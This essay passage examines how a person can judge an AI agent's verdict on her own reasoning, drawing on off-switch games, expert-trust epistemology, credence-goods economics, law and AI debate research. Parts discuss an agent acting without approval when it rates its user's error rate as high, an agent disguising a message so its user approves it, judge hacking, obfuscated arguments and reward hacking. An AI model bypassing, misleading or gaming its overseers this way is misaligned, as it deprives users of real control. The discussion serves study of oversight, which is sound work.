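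The losses would probably be greatest where Ruth most needs help. If she really is bad at estimating costs, she may struggle to follow an argument about how she estimates them. People do well to leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though it comes with no argument, because they have good reason to think that alarms respond to smoke. Hardwig's layperson has similar grounds for trusting her expert.

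A better rule would let the agent give a warning that Ruth cannot follow, provided it told her which part she could check. It could list the 14 overruns and add that its view of her estimates depends on a weighing it cannot show her. She might still trust the whole warning because the checkable part was accurate, but she would know which part she had not checked. Whether to listen to that part would depend on her reasons for trusting the agent.

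### When the agent has a reason not to wait

A requirement to wait for approval is less secure if the agent has a reason to get round it, and the agent may have one if it has a low opinion of its user. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off.

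Suppose Ruth's agent is considering whether to ask her friend to postpone the sale. It estimates a 0.7 chance that this would help her and a 0.3 chance that it would harm her. Helping is worth +10, harming is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting immediately therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If the agent waits and Ruth never makes a mistake, she approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. She then approves a good plan with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 7(1 − *e*), and approves a bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 3*e*. Waiting is now worth 7 − 10*e*.

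| Ruth's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 4 | 4 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.3, which is also the chance that the plan is bad. More generally, when the stakes on each side are equal, the agent should wait only if Ruth is less likely to misjudge the plan than the plan is to be bad. An agent that is 95% sure of its plan should wait only if her error rate is below 5%.

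Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, and that it gains by waiting for her decision if it thinks its action might be either good or bad. If it is certain what she wants, it should wait only if she is perfectly rational. Their model of human error assumes that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, whereas the calculation above uses a single error rate whatever the stakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies human error in a similar way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

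The agent's conclusion about Ruth is a reason to warn her, but it also suggests that she will misjudge a proposal to postpone this purchase. Suppose the agent estimates her error rate at 0.35 when it is really 0.1. It expects a value of 3.5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so it writes to her friend. At the true rate, waiting would have been worth 6. The agent may never discover its mistake, because it will not see what Ruth would have decided.

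Careless approval also weakens the case for waiting. If a user approved 97% of good plans and 86% of bad ones, roughly the rates suggested by the Claude Code data, waiting would be worth about 4.2, only slightly more than acting.

When a user and her assistant know different things, having the assistant always ask before acting may not be the best policy, even if she is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only the user knows which version of an operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version some code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average payoff is 1.75.

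Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent that knows everything relevant its user knows never needs to defer to her. An agent that has read all Ruth's mail still does not meet that condition, because only she knows whether "kitchen, £4,000" was a forecast or the most she was willing to lose. Giving the human more information can make it optimal for the agent to defer less often, so showing Ruth more of what the agent knows would not reliably make it defer more.

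### A veto that does not depend on the agent's opinion

One remedy is to make the agent wait regardless of what it thinks of the user. A developer can enforce this with separate software, such as Muse's security agent, or could build it into the agent's goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a design by Nayebi that uses ranked goals to keep an agent open to correction without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. If the agent ranked letting Ruth stop it above completing the task, no estimate of her error rate could justify going ahead.

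The main argument for such a veto is that the agent may be wrong about its user. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always follows orders with one that tries to infer what its owner really wants. The second robot does better if the owner is not perfectly rational and its model of her is accurate. But if its model leaves out things she cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient one.

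Ruth's agent could easily have this defect. If its model of her covers money but not friendship, it will treat every sum she knowingly risked for a friend as a mistake, then use those mistakes as evidence that she can't be trusted to decide. Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing considerations. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often it would have followed a first order had it acted on its own model. If it would not have done so nearly always, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

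The argument against an unconditional veto is that some people should not have one. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large off switch. Defenders can reply that the veto should belong to the child's parents. That works for toddlers, but an adult user may be drunk, or may be in a manic episode and about to give away her savings.

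The off-switch arithmetic also partly supports the critics. Suppose that whenever the agent estimates Ruth's error rate at above 0.3, the true rate is either 0.1 or 0.5. Waiting is worth 6 in the first case and 2 in the second, while acting is worth 4 in both. An unconditional veto does better on average only if the agent's high estimate is wrong more than half the time. If the estimate is right 80% of the time, waiting averages 2.8, compared with 4 for acting.

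But Ruth cannot confirm that 80%. If the veto lapsed whenever the agent judged her incompetent, it would fail in the cases where the agent had misjudged her. The calculation also assumes equal stakes. If a bad plan cost 20 instead of 10, acting would be worth only 1, and waiting would be better until her error rate reached about 46%. The calculation also ignores Ruth's right to decide what happens to her own money and friendships.

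These considerations favour an unconditional veto for a competent adult, at least over actions that are hard to reverse. A veto only lets her stop the agent, so it does less harm than a rule requiring the agent to obey every order. Stopping can still do harm, for example when a tax payment is due at midnight, but she will usually be able to change her mind later.

The agent can still voice objections while Ruth decides. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues for machines that may refuse an order, but includes a way for the user to override the objection. Ruth's agent could object to a payment once, give its reasons, and make the payment if she confirmed it. For nights when she might not trust herself, she could arrange in advance for a 24-hour delay on large transfers. The agent would then follow her rule and would not need to judge her state of mind.

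An agent could leave such a veto in place and still make it useless. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to make people less likely to overrule it. By this argument, the reason remains even if the agent's goal is their welfare, because it can make them less likely to overrule it without harming anyone. The argument is theoretical, and Clark accepts that researchers dispute how far real systems fit the description. Ruth's agent, for example, could describe the message to her friend as a routine scheduling note, and she would probably approve it.

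## Delegating trust

Ruth could also leave the agent free to speak and delegate trust to it, accepting its warning because of what she knows about the agent. People do this whenever they take a doctor's word for a diagnosis. Hardwig argued that such trust can be rational, but a layperson also needs to know how to get good grounds for it.

### Five grounds for believing an expert

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) takes up that problem for a novice who hears two experts disagree and knows too little about the subject to judge between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. In Ruth's case, she herself disagrees with the agent, but she can still ask what she could learn about the agent from each kind of evidence.

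Novices have difficulty using experts' arguments because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Ruth has read the 14 records, so the overruns are not esoteric to her, but the agent's weighing of 200 decisions is. Goldman suggests that a novice can compare experts indirectly, by how they handle objections. If one expert rebuts every objection and her opponent leaves some unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first expert knows more, even if he cannot assess the rebuttals.

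This method works poorly with a personal agent. Nobody argues against Ruth's agent except Ruth, and a language model can produce a reply to almost any objection in seconds. Goldman himself warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of knowledge, because a well-coached witness gives them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is an especially poor guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for it. Developers who train models on human ratings create something like that market.

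Agreement among experts counts for less if their opinions all come from the same source. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand followers agreeing with him adds no evidence. Agreement among copies of one AI model may similarly add little. People who know Ruth, such as the sister who complained by email that Ruth can never say no to a friend, could be better witnesses. But if the agent read that email before forming its view, it may be repeating the sister's opinion.

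Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that Goldman relies on here. The principle might fail when a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, because that choice gives others some reason to follow the same person. Ruth's agent, however, found her sister's email in the mailbox and did not pick her sister out as a good judge of character.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A credential therefore covers only what examiners know how to test. The nearest equivalents for an agent are benchmark scores and product reviews. A reviewer can check whether an agent booked the right table, but she would have no known correct answer to check its opinion of her reasoning against.

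Ruth can learn something about the developer's interests by finding out whether it earns money from subscriptions, advertising or commission. Users like agreement, so a warning that displeases her is at least not an obvious sales tactic. It would look more like one if the agent's next message recommended a different business through a listing site that pays the developer. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers the harder situation in which all the experts may have biases or interests of their own, or the layperson doesn't know which ones do, and suggests that we are often in it.

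An agent can also be biased without serving anyone's interest. Plans that run over budget tend to leave more invoices and worried emails than plans that cost what Ruth expected, so an agent that searches her mail will find the overruns more easily.

### What 300 successful errands show

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot check some claims when an expert makes them, but can easily check them later. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right.

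Suppose Ruth's agent has run 300 errands for her without a failure. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so at any higher rate she would very probably have seen a failure by now. In statistical terms, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of errands gives approximately this limit. She would need about 3,000 errands without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%, and a single failure in the 300 would have raised it from about 1% to about 1.6%.

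The calculation assumes that the errands are alike and that the agent stays the same, although a developer may replace the underlying model at any time. It also assumes Ruth notices every failure. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to 2%, and if she notices one in 20, it rises to about 20%.

She also learns little about the agent's other work from its errands. An agent could file 300 receipts correctly and still judge its user's thinking poorly, because the tasks have little in common. To assess its verdicts on her reasoning, she would need a record of which ones were right, and she seldom finds out. The table shows what she could conclude if all the verdicts she did find out about were right.

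| Verdicts that proved right, with none proving wrong | Highest error rate she cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |

After a year, Ruth might have three such verdicts. They would not be a random sample either, since she sees final bills only for plans she went ahead with. If she scores the verdicts herself when there is no bill to check them against, she is again using the judgement that the agent has questioned.

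*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem that Goldman set. But it grants that he had very good reasons for asking novices to assess the experts rather than the disputed issue, where the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Similarly, Ruth would find it easier to learn how a company makes money than to re-create how the agent weighed the different parts of her life.

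### Whether to set one's own reasons aside

If Ruth did find good grounds for thinking the agent a better judge than she is, she would still have to decide what to do with her own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace those reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. She counts someone as an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I would do better to adopt their beliefs than to work the matter out myself.

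A simple calculation shows the appeal of this view. Suppose Ruth and the agent each judge whether her estimates are too low, and the agent is right 80% of the time and Ruth 60%, with independent errors. In 100 cases they disagree 44 times, and the agent is right in 32 of those disagreements. If Ruth always defers, she is right 80 times. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right 70 times. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia's team were in roughly this position, since hours of their own research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

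Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all her own reasons cannot tell when an authority has said something outrageous. She thinks people should treat an expert as an adviser and weigh the expert's opinion with everything else they know. Defenders of Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous claim is a reason to stop regarding its source as an authority. But the listener has to consult some of the reasons she was supposed to have replaced to find the claim outrageous.

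The same numbers show how much Lackey's approach could help. Ruth is right in 12 of the 44 disagreements. Suppose that in eight of those 12 she remembers that the figure in her note was a ceiling, not a forecast. If she overrules the agent in those eight cases and defers in the rest, she is right 88 times. Weighing her own reasons helps if she can tell which of them the agent lacks, but it makes her less accurate if she overrules the agent merely because she feels sure.

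*Facing AI* (2023) explains why someone might extend Zagzebski's view to AI, which can draw on more evidence than a person and may become more reliable than human experts. Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the result "AI Preemptionism" and argues that the usual objections, such as uncritical deference, are stronger against it because AI systems are opaque and their authority tends to reinforce itself. He prefers an account on which the user considers her total evidence. This seems clearly better when the verdict is on the user's own reasoning, since she has some relevant evidence that nobody else has.

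Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. On the traditional view, an authority has beliefs and intends to pass them on. Rico Hauswald proposes a broader account that would include AI systems that lack beliefs or intentions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* counts him among the philosophers who revise human concepts to suit AI, and argues that this does little to answer the important questions. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions.

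*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) takes the middle position that language models can transmit information reliably but have no reflective grasp of why it is true. People established those grounds beforehand. This is reassuring when a model explains how a mortgage works, because accountants and lawyers settled the matter long ago. But nobody had worked out whether Ruth underestimates what her friends' plans will cost, so her agent was not passing on an answer that someone had already justified.

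Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and trust them to answer for it. They can also rely on instruments they don't understand, if someone trustworthy understands them and takes responsibility. With opaque AI, Koskinen argues, nobody fully grasps how the system reached its result, so nobody can take responsibility in the usual way.

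Koskinen writes about science, and a private user may not need such high standards. But if Ruth asks the developer to vouch for the warning, its engineers can at most vouch for how they built and tested the agent. They cannot explain why it chose those 14 decisions.

### Buying advice one cannot evaluate

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence qualities" for features of a product that a buyer cannot cheaply judge even after using it. Car repairs are the standard example, because a driver can tell that her car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox she paid for.

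In a 2006 review, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer identified conditions under which such a market works even though sellers know more than buyers. Buyers must be reasonably alike, and each must stay with the seller who made the diagnosis. Also, either the seller must be liable for a treatment that fails to solve the problem, or the buyer must be able to verify which treatment she received.

Verification can be enough when the seller makes the same profit on either repair. Suppose a small repair costs a garage £100 and a large one £400. If it charges £200 and £500, it earns £100 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If it charges £150 and £600, it earns £50 on the small repair and £200 on the large one, so a sensible customer should be suspicious. If the garage is instead liable for fixing the car, it can charge a single price and has an incentive to use the cheapest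 repair that works.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested these predictions with participants playing buyers and sellers. Liability made the market much more efficient, as the theory predicted, but verifiability had at best a minor effect. Giving sellers a chance to build a reputation also did little.

Like the garage with equal profits, the developer of a personal agent on a flat subscription receives the same fee whatever the agent concludes about Ruth. But reviewing 200 decisions uses more computing than reviewing 40, so the developer saves money if the agent does less. Ruth could not tell from the single sentence she received whether the agent had reviewed 200 decisions or 40. A log of the files it opened would show her part of the work she had paid for.

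Liability is harder to arrange. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the driver at least learns whether her car still breaks down, and she can complain if it does. If Ruth turns down the business because of a false warning, she gets no such evidence. She cannot show a court what she lost, and may never suspect that she lost anything. Liability could still work for a similar mistake, such as an agent misreading a lease and costing its user a deposit.

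### What developers promise about autonomy and dependence

A user who has no effective way to hold the developer accountable for an agent's bad verdict might look at what the developer has promised. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and conduct it aims for. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. It also wants Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest.

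In its constitution, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It compares some trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or encyclopaedia, and says that such trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable and the trust responds to how reliable it is. Ruth's trust could hardly meet the second condition, because she has so little evidence about the quality of the agent's verdicts.

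OpenAI makes comparable commitments in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It says the models should help people make their own best decisions and should not flatter them. The models should also support users' ties to other people instead of encouraging users to rely on them emotionally.

These promises are evidence of what the companies are trying to build, and critics can quote them when a product does something else, but they don't show that training has succeeded. The test of what a person would endorse on reflection also gives the agent a lot of latitude. An agent that thinks Ruth's judgement is poor might conclude that a wiser Ruth would want it to steer her, and she could not easily prove it wrong because the wiser Ruth is hypothetical.

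### Legal duties and audits

Lawyers have long dealt with clients who cannot evaluate the advice they buy. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor, must act in the client's interest and avoid conflicts of interest. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe a duty to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that loyalty to users would forbid.

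A duty of loyalty would help Ruth with Goldman's question about interests. It could forbid her agent from talking her out of one purchase to earn a commission on another. A duty of care would help less, because courts usually judge whether a doctor was negligent by what competent doctors would have done, and no established practice exists yet for judging a user's reasoning from her mail.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal right of oversight. It will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard their output and stop them. The high-risk categories include systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to education, but do not appear to include an agent that advises its own user on a private investment. Article 14 would cover a bank's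 use of AI to judge whether Ruth was creditworthy, but probably not her own agent's judgment of whether she was good with money.

The Act also places its duties of use on "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. Ruth therefore doesn't have these duties, but the exclusion shows that the drafters had organisations in mind, with trained staff to oversee the AI. Even if Article 14 did cover her agent, it would give her the means to reject the warning but wouldn't help her decide whether she should.

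Two California bills introduced in 2025 rely on third parties. An early version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 proposed enrolling AI auditors with the state and giving the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

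In Goldman's terms, certification is an appraisal by a third party, and AB 1405 would help people appraise those third parties. SB 813's early design offered buyers more appraisal in exchange for weaker liability, which could be a poor trade if the laboratory results on credence goods apply here.

Unlike Ruth, an auditor could test whether commission affects an agent's recommendations, whether its logs are complete, and whether it opens the records it reports as reviewed. To check the agent's verdicts, the auditor would need cases with known answers, which would require a study like the one described earlier, with volunteers and accountants.

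### An agent trained to resemble its user

A more radical approach is to build an agent that shares its user's goals. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes training a separate model for each person to emulate her personality, values and preferences. He objects that ordinary assistants serve their owners' interests and will follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches them. A model that copied its user would have no more reason to obey a fraudulent email than she would. Branwen writes that you could "trust it as much as you trust yourself, and for the right reasons".

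Branwen's agent would learn from the user's emails, chat logs and notes, and would keep adjusting its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as new text arrived. Several slightly different copies would run side by side. Disagreement between them would be a sign of uncertainty about the user's view, so the agent would ask the user and train on the answer to avoid having to ask again. The questions would be frequent at first and drop to a few hard ones a day. Branwen thinks an agent that never asks is "not trustworthy".

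The design does well on one of Goldman's grounds, because a copy of Ruth would have no commission to earn. But it has no track record yet. In the summer of 2026, Branwen was exploring a first prototype based on his own writing, and he expects an acceptable product would cost more than $1,000 a month. He also says the approach would not solve the larger problems of aligning AI.

An emulation would probably inherit its user's errors. Suppose Ruth's estimates for friends' plans are 20% too low, and she writes £8,000 for a plan that will cost £10,000. A model trained to predict what she would write does best by also writing £8,000. If it proposed £10,000, Ruth would think the figure too high and correct it, and the model would then train on her correction. Branwen makes the user the only judge of the agent's quality, so nothing in that process would catch the mistake.

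His answer is that the agent should produce what its user would, "but with higher quality", and should help her to develop. One commenter in the *Guardian Angels* discussion on the forum LessWrong replied that nearly all of the alignment problem is hidden in this phrase. To improve on Ruth, the agent has to know which of her habits are mistakes, and it cannot learn that by copying her. Another commenter feared "sycophancy hell" unless the agent was designed to challenge people's blind spots, and added that many people would not recognize useful criticism of themselves.

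A natural fix is for the agent to copy Ruth's values but not her beliefs. It would learn what she wants from her, and what things cost from her bank statements. This could work well for a kitchen or a holiday. But the agent would have to decide which parts of her behaviour express a value, and it could still mistake generosity to a friend for bad forecasting.

Values are not always stable enough to copy either. A commenter gave the example of someone addicted to sports betting, whose agent could help her find better odds or help her stop. Shared values also may not produce loyalty. Another commenter pointed out that some preferences refer to the person who has them, so a copy of someone who wants to get her own way might want to get *its* own way. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) criticise the "digital twin" metaphor, which they think people applied to personalised models without rigorously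 analysing whether it fits.

In a fuller version of the *Guardian Angels* discussion, one commenter argues that simple imitation also works against Branwen's aim of amplifying the user, because people gain most from a model that is good at different things than they are. This applies especially to advice about one's own reasoning. If Ruth trusts the copy exactly as much as she trusts herself, she cannot use its agreement to settle whether her judgement is sound.

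A faithful copy of Ruth could still help measure her habits. An accountant could ask it to estimate the costs of 100 old projects it had not seen and compare its estimates with the final bills. This would provide far more evidence than 14 overruns do. The copy would have to reproduce Ruth's estimates closely, though, and in the digital-twin research described earlier, models did worst at predicting people's choices about money.

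### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose a more general standard, under which an AI system deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it is demonstrably competent, if others can show that its claims are wrong when they are, and if it behaves as an intellectually virtuous person would. The virtues they list include truthfulness, humility about one's limits and willingness to revise a belief.

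| Property | What researchers can test now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Factual recall, legal and medical knowledge, whether a source supports a claim | Agreed thresholds for each field, and tests of whether an agent stays accurate as it meets new information |
| Falsifiability | Whether citations are correct and claims trace back to a source | A faithful account of how the agent reached its conclusion |
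| Virtue | Truthfulness, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy | A reliable sense of the agent's own limits, and a habit of looking for evidence against its view |

Most available tests use questions with known answers. Marchal and colleagues suggest that where people can no longer check the answers, evaluators should look at the process, for example whether the reasoning is consistent and the claims are testable. They also want agents to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. Ruth's agent would have done better by this standard if it had labelled the 14 overruns as facts and its view of her as an inference.

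The falsifiability requirements from Marchal and colleagues would help Ruth most. Under these requirements, an agent should be able to show, on request, what evidence it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. Ruth cannot see those weights herself. But the agent's account of them might not be faithful, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings may not scale to the largest systems.

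The conditions under which a conclusion fails are more useful, because Ruth can test them without knowing how the agent thinks. She could ask it to turn the warning into a forecast, for example that the next ten plans her friends propose will together cost at least 15% more than she estimates. She would label each of her estimates as a forecast, so that nobody could later mistake a spending ceiling for one. She could then check the agent's forecast against the bills, as an astronomer checks predictions against the sky.

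Ten plans are a small sample, and one disastrous kitchen could determine the total. If Ruth's friends propose four plans a year, the test will take two and a half years, and she has to decide about the business long before then. But she would at least be starting a track record for the kind of claim she needs to assess, which 300 successful errands could not give her.

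## Verifying by proxy

Testing her agent's forecasts would take Ruth years, but she could verify its warning by proxy now, by having another person or AI system check it. She might hire an accountant to go through her records, or give them to a second AI agent and ask it to criticise the first one's conclusion. She could also have two AI systems debate the warning in front of her, one defending it and the other attacking it.

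Each arrangement gives her something different to judge. An accountant gives her a verdict, which she can accept or ignore. A critic gives her objections, which she can check one at a time. Debaters compete to show her the evidence for their side and leave the verdict to her.

An accountant who charged £60 an hour and spent twenty minutes on each decision would cost her £4,000 for all 200, or £600 for a random sample of 30. He could phone Ruth and ask whether "kitchen, £4,000" was a forecast or a ceiling. His mistakes would probably also differ from a language model's, unless he used one to review her records.

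A person working with an AI does not always do better than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The average loss did not appear in the review's most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023. So Ruth should use an accountant for questions that accountants judge well, such as which payments count as business expenses.

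An AI critic is cheaper, and according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier experiments found that criticism written by a model helps people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. Models don't reliably correct their own work without outside feedback, so Ruth would gain little by asking her agent whether it was sure. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to very hard academic questions. With some pairs of models, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but with other pairs they were not.

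### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train systems that know more than their judges. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question. Over a fixed number of rounds, each makes short statements supporting its own answer and pointing out faults in the other's. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, so if honest arguments tend to win, both systems learn to make them.

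In Ruth's case, one system would argue that she underestimates what her friends' plans cost, citing the 14 overruns. The other might reply that 56 of her 160 other plans also ran over. If the first disputed that figure, the two could narrow their disagreement to a single plan, such as a holiday that only one of them counts as over budget. Ruth could then settle the point by reading that one record instead of all 200.

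Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This seems likely because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw and can choose the one the judge will find easiest to check. The threat of exposure should also discourage the liar from making claims the judge could test.

This argument has a counterpart in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time can use a written proof to settle problems in a class called NP. If she watches two perfect debaters instead, she can settle problems in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger. Real debaters are not perfect, so theorists have since looked for versions of debate that work when the debaters also have limited computing power.

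### Arguments too long to refute

The best-known objection concerns what Beth Barnes and Christiano called "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, in which neither debater can find the flaw. A dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps that leads to a false conclusion. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and that at least one step must be wrong, but cannot say which, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

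Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right. If the judge examines any one step, she will almost certainly find nothing wrong, but the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37%. The honest debater can tell the judge that there is probably an error somewhere, but could say the same about a long argument that happened to be sound. If the judge accepts such arguments, liars will use them, and if she rejects them all, she will lose some true conclusions.

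Ruth's agent could produce an argument like this without meaning to deceive anyone. It might say that it had weighed each decision on timing, size, who proposed it and a dozen other factors. A second agent might think the result was wrong but be unable to say which factor had been given the wrong weight.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 in response. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and show that its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. In the example above, the estimator could give each step 99.9%, which makes the whole argument unlikely. A prover that cannot locate the flaw has no reliable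 way to pick out a step whose probability is wrong.

The proof that honesty wins in this game assumes stability, roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. The 1,000-step argument fails this condition. If every step is certain, the estimator is wrong about each by only 0.1%, too little for a judge to notice, but together these errors lower the estimated probability of the whole argument to 37%. So the method protects honest debaters when a true claim has a stable argument behind it, and some true claims may not have one.

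Debate can also fail because of the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater may win if the judge makes systematic errors, a problem researchers call "judge hacking". If Ruth always believes whichever side speaks well of her friends, a system that learns this can win without refuting the other side's arguments.

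Developers have begun to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first model replies, and a judge model decides. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and RLAIF is training in which an AI model gives the feedback instead of a person. According to the overview in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the study provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method. In another 2026 experiment, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Ruth might benefit from this training without watching a debate, if it made her agent's first answer more honest.

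### Trials with human judges

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges instead heard a single consultant argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, they were less accurate with stronger consultants because they agreed with those consultants more often. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On tasks without hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

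*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream scientific views and people sceptical of them to judge claims about COVID-19. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant, and those with mainstream views benefited most. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong became 20.0% more confident after consultancy, compared with 9.9% after debate. This is only mildly encouraging for Ruth, because if her estimates are too low, she resembles the sceptics, who started with the wrong view and gained less from debate.

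The largest recent trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers required each copy to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted into agreement. Two copies of Ruth's agent could also drift into agreement if she asked them to debate.

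Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after people read a debate. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. In the consultancy group, where people could question a single copy of Claude arguing for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest. One group started ten percentage points behind the other and ended nine points ahead. With 80 people in one group and 92 in the other, a final gap of nine points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that people improved after reading a debate is stronger.

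Participants who judged a debate in this trial were right 61.3% of the time, but those who gave their confidence as at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. When the researchers combined individual judgements into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not raise accuracy further. If Ruth wanted several friends to judge a debate about her estimates, she would do well to collect their votes before they talked to each other.

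The same trial gives little support for leaving the judging to an AI instead. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

### Has anything beaten simply accepting the answer?

None of these trials shows that human judges do better with debate than with open consultancy with a capable model, where the AI argues for the answer it prefers. The trials with human judges compared debate with a consultant who argued for an assigned answer, which is easier to beat.

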